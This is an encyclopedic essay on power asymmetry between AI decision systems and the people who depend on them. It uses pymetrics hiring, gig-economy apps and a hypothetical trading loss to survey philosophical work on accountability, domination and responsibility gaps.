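# Power asymmetry between AI decision systems and the people who depend on them in business

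## What AI decision systems can do that people cannot

An AI decision system is software that scores, ranks, recommends or decides. Some systems follow rules that a programmer wrote. Others apply a model, which is a statistical formula fitted to past data. The newest are agents built on language models, which carry out a task in several steps. Firms use these systems to shortlist job applicants, grant credit, stop suspicious payments, set prices and trade. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work reporting that over 90% of US employers screen or rank applicants with algorithms.

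AI decision systems work faster, on more cases and with more data than the people who are supposed to check them, which is a capacity asymmetry. The firm that runs such a system can often decide what happens to an applicant or borrower who has no comparable power over the firm, which is a power asymmetry. Writers on business ethics and law disagree about how the two are connected and how either affects accountability, the arrangement under which a firm has to explain its conduct to someone who can judge it and enforce that judgement.

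### One application, from submission to rejection

Suppose that in 2021 a graduate applied for an analyst's job at a bank that used pymetrics, a company which screened applicants with computer games. The bank sent her to the pymetrics platform, where she played 12 or 16 games. pymetrics designed them to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust and the ability to plan, and they had nothing to do with banking.

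Before she applied, pymetrics had trained a classifier for the position, a model that sorts cases into two groups. For one group, the bank chose at least 50 of its current employees in the role, and pymetrics used records of how they had played its games. For the other, pymetrics drew random profiles from its own database. The model estimated how closely an applicant's play resembled that of the bank's current analysts rather than that of the people in the random profiles.

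Out came a score between 0 and 1. Say that hers was 0.46. Anything under 0.5 meant "do not recommend", and on average 41.8% of applications ended there. Bommasani and colleagues, who analysed some four million pymetrics applications from 2018 to 2022, count this as a rejection, because a hiring manager was unlikely to look any further. (Their data hold scores and recommendations. What a manager saw on the screen varied: some employers preferred red, yellow and green, others five bands.)

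Here pymetrics is the vendor, the company that builds and supplies the system. The bank is the deployer, the firm that uses the system in its business. The hiring manager is the supervisor, the employee meant to check, approve or stop what the software does. The graduate is the decision subject, the person the decision is about. It is hard to say which of the other three rejected her. The vendor chose the games and the method, the bank chose the fifty employees she did not resemble, and the manager saw only a label, if he opened the file.

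### Speed

The average position in the pymetrics data drew 2,404 applications. If a recruiter spent two minutes on each, reading them all would take about 80 hours, or two full working weeks. Reading only the applications that the software rejected would still take about 33 hours.

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that people could not feasibly review all the applications. A manager with only an afternoon could not, but most of the employers in their data had revenues of at least $5 billion a year and could have paid for 80 hours of reading. Presumably they judged it not worth the money. The software let them take in thousands of applications without employing anyone to read them, and a supervisor who receives the output without 80 hours to read the applications cannot check it. People do depart from the ranking when there are fewer applications. In earlier research that Bommasani and colleagues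 cite, between 18% and 31% of applicants in the bottom half could still reach the shortlist.

Speed can mean more than getting through many cases quickly. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022), a philosophical paper on automated judgement, distinguishes four senses of it. One is duration, or how long a decision takes. Susser worries that the thing being judged also takes time to unfold. A post that reads like a death threat may turn out, a few messages later, to be part of a plan to lure a friend to a surprise party, and a filter that blocks the post immediately acts before that evidence exists.

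Timing is when the decision takes effect. A bank whose software can assess a payment while it is still pending can stop a fraud, whereas a slower bank would have to try to recover the money afterwards. This helps the customer unless the software is wrong, in which case she is harmed before anyone has heard her side. Frequency is how often the judgement is repeated. Credit bureaus once updated scores roughly monthly but now adjust them constantly, so a borrower who makes a mistake has less time to correct it before it counts against her. Susser uses "lived time" to mean how the person concerned experiences all this, including whether she has time to understand a decision and contest it. He says he can only speculate about this last dimension.

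Firms impose fast decisions on some people more than others. Susser describes lenders that install devices in cars so they can disable a car remotely the moment the borrower misses a payment. They do this mainly to subprime borrowers, who have poor credit records, while borrowers with better scores get a few days' grace. Facebook reserved a slower review by better-trained staff for posts by politicians and celebrities.

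Faster decisions can also shift work to a later stage. Social media companies automated the removal of posts, accepted the errors for a while, and then had to build slow and costly appeals when users demanded them. Susser calls this displacement. His paper relies on argument and examples, not measurements, so it cannot show how much of the saving usually remains after the later work is counted. It does help locate the burden, which most likely falls on the person subject to the decision if nobody can appeal.

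### Scale

A model can repeat the same mistake with every similar applicant, because it applies one formula to everybody. Suppose the bank's fifty analysts all play fast, and the model comes to give weight to fast play. An applicant with an injured wrist will score low, and so will every other applicant with slow hands, for as long as the formula stays the same. A department of twenty recruiters might make just as many mistakes, but recruiters have different habits and prejudices, so their mistakes would fall on different people for different reasons. An applicant whom one recruiter turned down would have some chance with another.

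AI decision systems can also reuse the same inputs in later decisions. pymetrics stored an applicant's game results and reused them for any application she made through its platform in the next 330 days, so one bad session could affect all of those applications.

In *AI and Inequality*, a chapter on prediction in employment, the legal scholar Kim (2022) argues that if errors fall more or less at random, it may be enough to give each person a right to see the basis of a decision and dispute it. But a model that errs systematically does harm beyond the individuals it misjudges. When a lender's model refuses mortgages across one neighbourhood, for example, residents with money move out, conditions get worse, and one borrower's successful complaint does not repair the damage.

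The firm often has no way to notice and correct the model's mistakes. The bank sees how the analysts it hired turn out, but not how the rejected graduate would have done, so it can never count her rejection as a mistake. Kim grants that human recruiters have exactly the same blind spot. But the missing feedback undermines one of the software's main selling points, that it improves with experience, as a junk-mail filter does when users move a message out of the wrong folder.

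Repetition also has a large advantage. An error in a formula sits in one place, so a single repair corrects every later decision. Formulas are also easier to test. Because the models return the same answer every time, Bommasani and colleagues could compute the result each applicant would have received for positions she never applied to, a test nobody can run on twenty recruiters.

### Data

The bank and its vendor together held the graduate's game results, those of at least fifty of the bank's own analysts, and a database of other players to compare her with. According to Kim, other vendors collect résumés, answers to set questions, traces of applicants' online activity, and recorded interviews, from which software infers personality based on facial expressions and speech.

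A firm may also infer what an applicant never told it. *The Tyranny of Data?* (Lepri, Staiano and colleagues, 2016) describes research that combined Facebook "likes" with a small amount of survey data and accurately predicted men's sexual orientation, ethnic origin, religious and political preferences, and use of alcohol and drugs. The paper is mostly about public services, but the inference works the same way for an employer or an insurer, so applicants are less able to protect themselves by withholding information.

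A system can hold more data about a person and still be wrong about her. It is disputed whether game results predict success in a job; Bommasani and colleagues cite several critics but did not test this themselves. Kim adds that models of this kind use patterns in past data without a theory of what causes good work, so a pattern may no longer hold when conditions change.

The graduate knows that she played some games and that the bank rejected her. Unless the bank chooses to tell her, she does not know which employees it used as the benchmark, where the cut-off was, or whether a person ever opened her file. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) build on earlier work on opaque algorithms to classify the causes of such ignorance. One is that firms conceal the details for commercial reasons. In an Australian case they cite, an applicant could not obtain information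 on how software had calculated a rent subsidy, because the system belonged to an outside company that protected it as intellectual property. Another cause is technical complexity, since a layperson could not understand the file even if she received all of it. A third is that the model's arithmetic does not match human reasoning, which makes it hard for even experts to interpret. A weighted combination of many measurements of game play does not contain a reason like "too little experience", and someone who demands one may get an explanation invented to fit the result.

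Different kinds of opacity need different remedies. A court can order a firm to disclose information, and an expert can interpret a technical file, but neither can find a human reason in a formula that doesn't contain one. Cobbe and colleagues also describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when a firm doesn't record how it came to buy a system or what it intended the system to do. Good record-keeping would do much to fix this, provided the firm doesn't keep so many useless records that the useful ones are hard to find.

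### When capacity becomes power

These capabilities alone do not give anyone power over anyone else. Kim gives the example of a junk-mail filter, which sorts more messages than a person could and adapts as spammers change their tactics. The capacity asymmetry is enormous, but it does the user almost no harm, because she and the email company both want the junk gone and a mistake only means she has to glance into another folder. If an employer used similar software to search its employees' messages for signs of union organising, the technique would be nearly the same. But the employer's interests would conflict with those of its staff, and it would have the means to act on what it found.

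Kim explains the difference partly by whether interests align. The sociologist Richard Emerson supplies the rest. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to the habit of calling a person or group "powerful" without saying over whom; power, he argued, is a property of a relation. He built his account on dependence. The dependence of A on B, written $D_{AB}$, rises with how much A wants something that B controls, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. The power of A over B, $P_{AB}$, is the amount of resistance on B's part that A could overcome. His premise joins the two:

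$$P_{AB} = D_{BA}, \qquad P_{BA} = D_{AB}$$

A's power over B equals B's dependence on A, and vice versa. A's power advantage is the difference between the two powers, $P_{AB} - P_{BA}$. Emerson left the precise form of dependence to empirical work, so the equations are useful for describing a case but not for calculating the power in it.

In this sense, A can have power over B without using it, and the power shows only when A demands something that B would rather not give. An email company may therefore hold some power over its users that it has no occasion to use. Users' ability to move easily to a competitor keeps that power small, which aligned interests alone would not do.

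The more the graduate wants the job and the fewer others are open to her, the more she depends on the bank. The bank has 2,403 other applicants. In Emerson's account, an alternative is less available the harder it is to obtain, so rivals whose applications nobody has time to read are poor alternatives to her. A system that scores their applications at almost no cost makes them good alternatives. The bank then depends less on any single applicant, and its power advantage over each of them grows. This effect requires many applicants, and a bank with three qualified applicants would gain very little power from the same software.

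Kim similarly expects, on legal grounds, that these tools will tend to strengthen the dominant party in an unequal relationship. She presents this as a risk, and her examples illustrate it but do not measure it.

Emerson also derived four ways an unequal relationship can become more balanced. The weaker party can want what the stronger party offers less, or find it elsewhere. The stronger party can come to value what the weaker one offers. Or the weaker parties can join together and cut off the stronger party's alternatives, as a union does. Applicants would struggle to do this because they compete with one another and mostly never meet.

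Emerson counts only people and groups as actors, so on his account the software has no power over the hiring manager who supervises it, even when the manager falls far behind it. The bank does have power over the manager, because it decides how many hours he gets for checking and what happens to him if he holds up the queue.

### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability narrowly enough to check against a case, whereas the word often means little more than good behaviour. Accountability in this sense is a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these have to be present. A firm that publishes a report on its hiring software has been transparent, but it has not accounted to anyone if nobody in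 particular can question the report or act on it.

Bovens was writing about European Union institutions. Cobbe and colleagues apply his scheme to automated decisions. The actor might be the bank or the vendor, and the forum might be a court, a regulator, an auditor, a professional body, an elected committee or the affected person herself. Each forum needs different information. A regulator may want the selection rates for a whole year, while the graduate wants to know what happened to her.

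The capacity asymmetry causes harm at the first two stages. A bank cannot explain a score that nobody in the bank understands, and the vendor may decline to explain it. *Rethinking corporate responsibility in the age of Artificial Intelligence* (Pazdera, 2026) describes how this happens inside a firm: managers come to rely on the output, technical staff treat ethical problems as technical ones, and directors who are legally responsible for oversight often lack the knowledge to exercise it. Pazdera also warns of explanations that cite a policy or a model's design without addressing whether the decision was fair to the person. The article is conceptual and reports no survey of firms, so it identifies one way accountability can fail but not how common that failure is.

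The speed and scale of AI decision systems make their decisions harder to question. A bank may fill a post before a graduate it rejected has worked out what to ask. She also sees only her own rejection, and an error that affects a thousand applicants is visible only to someone who can compare their cases. That is usually the vendor or the deployer, who have the least reason to look for it.

At the third stage, the graduate lacks power over the bank. She can ask for its reasons, but she cannot penalize it for bad ones, because it does not need her. Cobbe and colleagues observe that people often have little real choice but to submit to automated decisions, and they doubt that the public should have to study the models involved. A clearer explanation would not give the graduate any power over the bank, so she needs a forum that does not depend on it. Bovens's scheme allows for a forum that cannot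 impose penalties itself. An ombudsman, for instance, can expose a failing and leave parliament to apply pressure.

People who accept most of this draw four different conclusions from it. Some think AI decision systems give firms a power over other people's options that the firms must justify to those people, even when they use it kindly. Others worry about fast systems that learn, because no person can fairly be blamed for what software did if no person could foresee or control it. A third group holds the firm responsible because it chose the system, profits from it and already answers for what it does, much as it answers for its staff. A fourth group thinks automated decisions can serve people better than human ones, since human recruiters, for example, have moods and prejudices of their own and are much harder to test.

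## The view that AI gives firms power they must justify

Several political philosophers argue that an AI decision system extends the power of the firm that runs it, and that the firm must justify this power even when using it well. In *Trust the System* (Blog of the APA, 2026), the philosopher Orlando Lazar quotes Faizal Dualeh, whose manager at an Amazon warehouse told him that "the machine fired you" for working below the required rate. On this view, Amazon fired him, because it chose to measure its staff with software and to dismiss people based on the result.

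### Lazar's argument

Seth Lazar, a different philosopher with the same surname, makes the argument in a general form. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) uses the title term for automated systems that people use to exercise power over others by largely determining what those others may know, what they may have and what options they have. In his sense, A has power over B if A can significantly affect B's interests, options, beliefs or desires and B cannot do the same to A. Emerson compared the power each side has over the other, whereas Lazar uses "power" only for one-way control.

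AI can increase such power in degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how large and how reliable A's effect on B is. A lender that can disable a car remotely gains power over the borrower because the penalty for default becomes certain, even if it is no harsher. Suppose that being without the car costs a borrower $500, and that the lender's debt collectors used to catch one defaulter in five. The expected cost of missing a payment was $100. If software disables every defaulter's car, the expected cost rises to $500.

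Scope is how much of a person's life an actor can reach, and it grows as people depend on software for more of what they do. Concentration is how many people one actor has power over. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again and that US courts consult when they set bail. Changing bail decisions across several jurisdictions once required going through legislatures or courts. The chief executive of Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, can now do it by telling engineers to use a different measure of fairness.

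Lazar thinks an AI system may itself hold power if it learns its own rules and runs at a speed and scale beyond the control of its designers and deployers. If they keep effective control, he treats the system as their tool. By saying a system holds power, he means that it can affect people substantially, could do otherwise, and is under nobody's effective control, not that it is conscious or morally responsible. This hardly describes the pymetrics model, which applied one fixed formula and which the bank could have stopped using.

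Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that firms must do more than use their power well, because power over others is open to objection whatever its purpose. It exposes people to a risk of wrongful interference, which counts against their freedom. It places the powerful above them, however well they are treated, which counts against their equality. And when a few executives set the terms on which millions of people live, those millions are not governing themselves. Lazar accepts that a good enough purpose can outweigh these objections, but only if no less objectionable means would achieve something comparable, and he thinks some wrong remains even then.

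Lazar therefore judges separately what the powerful use their power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. A bank might use its power for an excellent purpose, such as hiring capable analysts, and still use it in the wrong way. Lazar borrows his standard for how power should be used from the rule of law. The powerful should keep within set limits, follow rules that people can know in advance, and treat like cases alike. People should be able to see and answer the reasons for decisions against them, and there should be a way to replace decision-makers who keep breaking the rules.

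Lazar illustrates the "who" with the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments wanted phones to help trace people's contacts. Google and Apple controlled the necessary Bluetooth software, and they adopted a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not support manual contact tracing. The companies may have struck the right balance between privacy and health, but Lazar objects that the health authorities of democratic states should have made that decision.

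Lazar also sets out a publicity requirement, under which any reasonably competent member of a community should be able to determine that those who govern it do so legitimately and have the right to govern. He imagines a town that wants a hundred special constables to fine people for littering. A computer picks them at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, one of the constables orders a passer-by to pick up some litter. Even if the computer did choose her, she cannot show it, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her any authority.

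If the publicity requirement applied to the bank, the bank would have to be able to say what rule it applied, what data the model learned from, whether similar applicants got similar results, whether a slightly different session of play would have reversed the outcome, and which people made these choices. It would not have to explain every weight in the model. Lazar thinks the powerful owe such explanations mainly to the political community and only partly to the person affected, so the bank might satisfy him by explaining its system in general without writing to the graduate. The graduate's own right to an explanation is a separate legal matter.

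### Ride-hail and delivery apps

Muldoon and Raekstad (2022), in *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, make a more specific charge of domination against companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. They write in the republican tradition of political philosophy, which understands freedom as the absence of domination. On this view, a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked.

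On their definition, B dominates A exactly when B can interfere with A's choices and A has no control over how B does so. Interference includes attaching a penalty to an option. The republican theorist Philip Pettit gives the example of someone choosing between X, Y and Z. If another person penalises Z, she must now choose between X, Y and "Z-minus", which counts as interference even if she picks Z-minus. Domination is algorithmic when an algorithm directly determines some or all of how the power operates, so that instructions can reach the worker without a person having to interpret them or decide anything.

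Managers in an ordinary firm control what workers know, what tasks they do, and how the firm assesses and rewards them. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that the apps strengthen all these powers. They cite 2016 research which found that Uber showed drivers a passenger's average rating but not the destination, so a driver could not tell whether the trip was worth taking. The company records every part of the job and employs analysts to study the records, while drivers trade guesses about the algorithm on WhatsApp.

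The apps control tasks largely through dynamic pricing, in which software changes what a job pays from one moment to the next. If a driver plans to work near her home until nine, and the company lowers the rate there and raises it across town, she will earn less by staying, though nobody has ordered her to move. She can't negotiate the rates or how the company sets them. The rates depend on demand forecasts, which are often wrong, and the company can tailor rates to a particular worker's past behavior.

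Passengers assess drivers by rating them, and the company uses the ratings to reward drivers or close their accounts. Drivers in one study feared for their jobs once their ratings fell below 4.7 out of 5. Muldoon and Raekstad also point out that a human supervisor sometimes makes concessions, such as letting someone off after a bad week. Workers have nobody to ask for such concessions when an app answers their enquiries with template replies.

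On Muldoon and Raekstad's account, Uber's management dominates drivers because the company can worsen their options and they have no effective control over when or how it does so. Efficient dispatching does not require this kind of power. CoopCycle, a federation of delivery co-operatives, also has software that matches couriers with orders by location, calculates their routes and estimates delivery times, but its members own the business. They can decide together what the software should optimise and how long a delivery should take, and they can set up an open procedure, with appeals, for disciplining one another. Domination does not depend on low pay or bad treatment, so a company could raise its rates and still dominate its drivers. Muldoon and Raekstad dismiss voluntary pledges to do better for the same reason, because such pledges leave the company's power unchanged.

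Muldoon and Raekstad do not say how much control is enough. A courier who loses every vote in her co-operative also works under rules she didn't choose. They concede that managers could come to dominate members who take little part, and that co-operatives may struggle to survive against companies that pay less. Still, comparing co-operatives with companies makes it plausible that the domination comes from who controls the software, since much of the software does the same job in both.

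Muldoon and Raekstad also disagree with Lazar about systems that escape human control. Even if an app one day needed little or no human intervention, they would still say the bosses dominate the workers, because the bosses chose to install it and choose to keep it running.

### Exit and voice

Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, extends the republican account to hiring and management. She starts from the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving it, which he called exit, or by complaining in order to change it, which he called voice. Capasso argues that AI can weaken both.

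Her strongest example, which concerns voice, is Frank, a system Deliveroo used to rank its riders in Italy by reliability and participation. A lower rank could mean less access to future work. Riders who cancelled a shift at short notice lost standing, whether their reason was trivial or they were ill, caring for a relative or on strike. Emerson's remedy for weak parties was to join together and withhold what the stronger party needs, but riders who did so under Frank risked losing later work. Trade unions sued, and in December 2020 a court in Bologna found that the ranking discriminated against riders with legitimate reasons for absence. The court ordered Deliveroo to compensate the unions, but according to Capasso the algorithm did not change.

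Capasso also describes job applicants with non-Western names who change their profiles to look more Western because they expect software to discriminate against them, though no employer told them to. She therefore prefers to speak of systemic domination, which arises from social norms and the structure of the labour market and may have no identifiable dominator. This covers cases that Muldoon and Raekstad leave out by focusing on bosses. It also makes accountability harder, because there may be no company to sue, as there was for the unions in Bologna.

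Capasso's remedy is workplace democracy, in which workers have equal power over the rules they work under, including a say before the firm installs a system. Orlando Lazar's essay adds a reason to care about this, drawn from a line of thinkers going back at least to John Stuart Mill. They worried that people who spend their days carrying out orders will lose the habits that democracy needs outside work, such as arguing about common problems and resisting those in charge. A worker in a British supermarket warehouse told researchers that the phrase there was "just trust the system".

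It is hard to say how far this has gone. Orlando Lazar cites an OECD study in which 90% of US firms and 74% of European firms used software to automate management at least in part, but he notes that much of this is as basic as recording when people arrive and leave. However, 55% of the US firms monitored the content and tone of employees' conversations. Lazar also admits that the evidence is inconclusive on whether democratic workplaces make people better citizens, partly because there are so few of them to study. He raises the question of how worried people should be but doesn't yet answer it.

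### Going elsewhere

A driver who dislikes Uber can delete the app, and a graduate whom one bank turns down can apply to another. Some republican theorists think such alternatives are enough to prevent domination. Bryan (2022) reports in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market* that Pettit and Frank Lovett treat exchange in a competitive market as a model case of freedom from domination, because no buyer or seller can impose a price on the rest. Robert Taylor adds that the state should make it easy for workers to leave, through policies such as antitrust and grants of capital, so that an employer who tries to exploit a worker will lose her.

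The objection is even stronger when applied to hiring. A job offer adds an option to those a person already has. When the bank rejected the graduate, she kept every option she had before, so it is hard to see how the bank interfered with her.

O'Shea (2019), in *Are Workers Dominated?*, takes both points seriously. He replies to the first that an agreement can create arbitrary power as well as prevent it. A desperate person might rationally agree to sell himself into slavery, but he would still be a slave. A worker who can quit puts some pressure on her boss, but less if she has no better option. Labour law also constrains the boss, but it leaves him free to set the pace of work and change people's roles, and workers often can't enforce its rules.

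Pettit does count some refusals as interference. A pharmacist who refuses for no good reason to sell an urgently needed medicine interferes with the patient, because she makes the patient's situation worse than normal. O'Shea objects that employers and workers have never agreed on what is normal at work, and that powerful employers can change it. If everyone grows used to insecure hours, an employer who withholds secure ones no longer makes anybody worse off than normal. Similarly, if job applicants came to expect that no person would read their applications, a bank that left them unread would not be interfering by Pettit's test.

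O'Shea proposes a test that does not depend on custom. One party dominates another to the extent that it can arbitrarily determine whether the other has what they need to function as an equal citizen. These needs include food, shelter, medical care and education, as well as the ability to live without shame and take part in politics. Employers can hold this power together without conspiring, even if none of them holds it alone. If a woman needs a wage to live and each employer may refuse her at will, her standing depends on their combined decisions, and more so if they all screen applicants with the same software.

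Whether someone is dominated under this test depends on their circumstances. O'Shea says that a rich lawyer who needs her colleagues' favour to become a partner may feel pressure to flatter them, but they do not dominate her, because her standing as a citizen is secure. By the same reasoning, a graduate with savings and other good prospects may be able to complain that the bank treated them unfairly, but not that it dominated them. A recent migrant who drives for Uber to pay the rent is in a very different position. So "domination" describes the delivery apps better than it describes much graduate recruitment.

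It also follows that governments could reduce domination without changing the software. O'Shea says that if people have secure access to these essentials without a job, even the only employer in town cannot dominate them. Capasso disagrees, arguing that a basic income would make it easier to leave but would not change who sets the rules inside the firm, and that a worker might just move from one master to another. Bryan also thinks that people with reasonable alternatives to a job can remain dominated if they still need other people's permission or co-operation to do any productive work.

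O'Shea's argument seems stronger. A worker who knows she can leave without losing much has a real check on her boss, even if she'd rather have a vote. But accepting this concedes much to the exit objection, because whether the charge of domination holds then depends on what would happen to particular workers if they left. We can't learn that from philosophical argument.

### An old power

Employers timed, ranked and dismissed workers long before they had software to do it. Muldoon and Raekstad describe algorithmic management as an extension of powers that bosses already had, "not a radically new form of power". Kellogg, Valentine and Christin, in *Algorithms at Work*, likewise place it in an older history in which managers introduce technology to get more value from labour and workers resist. They identify six mechanisms of algorithmic control, including restricting what workers can do and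 recommending what they should do, both of which foremen did before software.

Defenders of this view reply that more of the same power can matter a great deal. A human manager gets tired and can watch only a few people at once, and these limits protected workers even where no law did. A foreman could not have changed the pay of a thousand drivers every few minutes. If domination depends on how far one person can interfere with another's choices, removing these limits increases it.

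The evidence for an overall increase in firms' power over workers is weaker than the argument. Muldoon and Raekstad rely on other people's field studies of ride-hail and delivery work, and they conclude that workers are less free if the apps let bosses interfere more and workers can't control that interference. In the same studies, workers say they like choosing when to log on, which few foremen allowed. A fair comparison would weigh a driver's loss of control over prices and information against her greater control over her hours, ideally with a taxi driver who works for a human dispatcher as the baseline. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that companies also use prices to steer workers' hours, which makes the gain smaller than it looks, but they do not show that it is zero.

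If the firm already dominated its workers before it adopted the algorithm, switching the algorithm off would only return them to the earlier degree of domination.

### Firms and states

People developed the standards of published rules, due process and democratic authority for governments, which can imprison their citizens. A bank that hires analysts is choosing its own staff with its own money, so it may seem absurd to expect it to have democratic authority.

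Lazar replies that his standards depend on the power involved rather than the type of institution, and that they are stricter in some cases than in others. If a man loves a woman who does not love him, she has power over him, but she owes him no procedure, because whom she loves is hers to decide. The standards become stricter as the stakes rise, and stricter still when someone uses power to govern, which he defines as settling, implementing and enforcing the norms that determine how an institution functions. States are the most obvious example, but a company that writes rules for a very large number of people and enforces them automatically is also governing.

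This covers Uber well, since Uber sets the terms of work for its drivers and punishes those who break them. It covers the bank less well, because the bank is filling a vacancy and doesn't rule over the graduate, though the stakes for her may be high. Announcing an earlier version of his argument in *New Draft*, Lazar tied publicity to new power relations in general. In the later paper he calls for publicity only where power governs, so a single employer's hiring may fall outside the requirement. The argument would apply more naturally to a vendor whose model sets the terms of entry to much of an industry.

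The demand for proper authority is the hardest to transfer. Lazar grounds the authority to govern in democratic authorisation, and a bank could answer that it already has this because elected legislatures allow employers to choose their staff. Lazar has a partial answer in his discussion of online copyright. Governments left large platforms to enforce copyright law, and the platforms remove more than the law requires because they want to avoid liability. In his view, they are rewriting a law they had permission to enforce. An employer's general permission to hire may likewise not cover everything its software does. Someone would still have to say where that permission ends, and Lazar does not do so for hiring.

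Workplace democracy avoids this difficulty for people who already work at a firm, but not for applicants, who are not members and have no vote. For example, a bank owned by its analysts could vote to hire only people who resembled them.

### A perfectly accurate system

If the bank's model never made a mistake, many people would see nothing to complain about. A patient will usually take a treatment that doctors can't explain if it works better than one they can.

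Lazar answers that the same reasoning would excuse a "wise and benign" dictator, whom people would still have good reason to overthrow. He also thinks medicine is a special case. Researchers can test a treatment in trials, patients often have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient both want the patient to recover. But the bank never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, and its interests differ from theirs. So outside a thought experiment, nobody could easily confirm that the model was perfect.

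*Freedom at Work* removes this practical doubt with a thought experiment in which a central algorithm distributes benefits and burdens and administers the laws. The resulting society is just, but the system is too complex for anyone to understand why. People there don't need explanations to correct injustices, since there are none. Anyone who still finds something missing must value understanding for another reason. Lazar offers one when he compares such a community to a man who makes every decision by horoscope and happens to do well. The man directs his life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands them.

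On Lazar's view, perfect accuracy would not fully answer the complaint. He accepts that a person who received the right decision will often have no valid objection of her own, but the community can still object because its members had no say in how the firm governs them. Muldoon and Raekstad think the individual can still object too, because a company that sets every driver's pay correctly today could stop tomorrow. Someone who cares only about outcomes will find both replies unconvincing, and probably no further fact about the software would change their mind.

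The bank chose to judge applicants by their resemblance to at least fifty of its own analysts. Even if a model measured that resemblance perfectly, the graduate could ask why a bank should hire people for playing games the way its current staff do.

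## The view that fast, learning systems leave no one responsible

Amazon chose the software that measured Faizal Dualeh's work, so it makes little sense to say that a machine fired him. Some philosophers think this reasoning fails once software learns for itself, because it may then do things that nobody chose or could have foreseen. They use the term "responsibility gap" for a harm that it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for.

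### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, introduced the idea by way of ordinary machines. A manual tells the user what a machine will do, and a user who follows it accepts responsibility for the results. If a candle burns down a house while the owner is using it properly, we hold the owner responsible. If the candle explodes, we turn to the manufacturer, because candles don't normally do that and the owner had no way to control it. His argument about learning machines runs roughly as follows:

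1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to have acted differently.
2. When a machine goes on learning while in use, neither its maker nor its user can predict or control everything it does.
3. Some of what such machines do causes harm.
4. So there are harms for which it is not fair to hold anyone responsible.

Most of the paper defends the claim about learning machines. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and correct every error. In a neural network, what the machine has learned is spread across numerical weights that no one can read, so the designer can only run test cases and observe the results. In reinforcement learning, a system improves by trial and error, and if it keeps learning while in use, earlier tests may no longer describe its behavior. Matthias points out that errors in such a system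 are not defects, since it learns by trying things that may not work.

One of his examples is an office tower lift that adapts to traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at considerable cost. The manufacturer can say that the lift has changed its own settings since installation. The manufacturer might even be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually reach a minimum, but it could not have predicted what the lift would do that day.

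### A trading loss and a rejected applicant

Suppose an investment firm runs a program that learns to trade by trial and error. One morning it sells shares in a pattern it has never used before, drives the price down and loses $3 million in 40 seconds. The trader on duty reaches the off switch after a minute. The programmer implemented the learning method correctly, and the head of the desk tested the program for months. It seems unfair to blame any of them for the sale.

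Matthias gives several reasons why people cannot supervise such machines, and they roughly match the machines' advantages in speed, data and scale. The trader lacks control because the program moves too fast for him to act in time. He also lacks knowledge, because if the program responds to thousands of price movements he hasn't seen, he can't tell whether a sale is foolish, even with all day to think.

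Scale matters mainly because it makes supervision expensive. Matthias says supervision is sometimes impossible for economic reasons, and remarks that nobody would need a program that detects lung cancer if an expert could watch over every machine. This is the weakest support for his argument, because an employer that won't pay for 80 hours of reading has chosen not to know what is in the applications, which is a much worse excuse than being unable to know.

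The argument applies poorly to the graduate whom the bank rejected, because the pymetrics model had stopped learning before it scored her. The bank may not have foreseen her score, but it could have foreseen that a model built on fifty of its analysts would pass over people who play the games differently. The argument would be stronger if the model had retrained every night on managers' latest choices and, by spring, had begun to mark people down for pausing between games, but even then someone would have decided to let it retrain with nobody checking.

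The same objection applies to the trading desk. Although nobody foresaw that particular sale, everyone knew that a learning program would sometimes do something new and do it quickly. We don't usually require people to foresee a harm in detail before we blame them. We blame a drunk driver for hitting someone even though he didn't know whom he would hit, or whether he would hit anyone.

Matthias says that even if 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance, that guarantees nothing about a given lift, so the figure doesn't help with responsibility. This seems too quick, because a firm that knows how often a program fails can decide how much money to let it trade. He also allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer lift to sell.

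Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there are no responsibility gaps. Either the harm was blameless or people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators are indirectly to blame, and the central question is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable. By similar reasoning, the head of the desk is to blame if she could easily have capped the program's losses and didn't, but if she took every reasonable precaution, the loss was bad luck for the firm.

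To apply this test, people need to know what counts as a reasonable precaution. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) discusses Simpson and Müller's point that bridges sometimes collapse without anyone being to blame, and that society accepts this if engineers have made the risk as low as they feasibly can. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet shown how far we can set such standards for AI, whose behaviour is harder to predict and depends on several companies. So a weaker form of Matthias's conclusion still holds. Nobody may be to blame for the sale itself, and it may be unclear for some years how careful the people who chose the program should have been.

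### Other kinds of responsibility

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also think Matthias dealt with only one kind of responsibility, culpability, which means deserving blame. They argue that gaps in culpability are older than learning machines, because in any large organisation a bad result can come from small contributions by many people, each with a fair excuse. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. It describes the graduate's case better than Matthias's argument does, since the vendor, the bank and the hiring manager each contributed to her rejection.

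A person may also be unable to explain their own decision, whether or not anyone blames them for it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call this a gap in moral accountability, and give the example of a doctor who relies on a diagnostic program and can't tell the patient the reasons for the diagnosis. The hiring manager would be in the same position if the graduate called him and asked what was wrong with her application.

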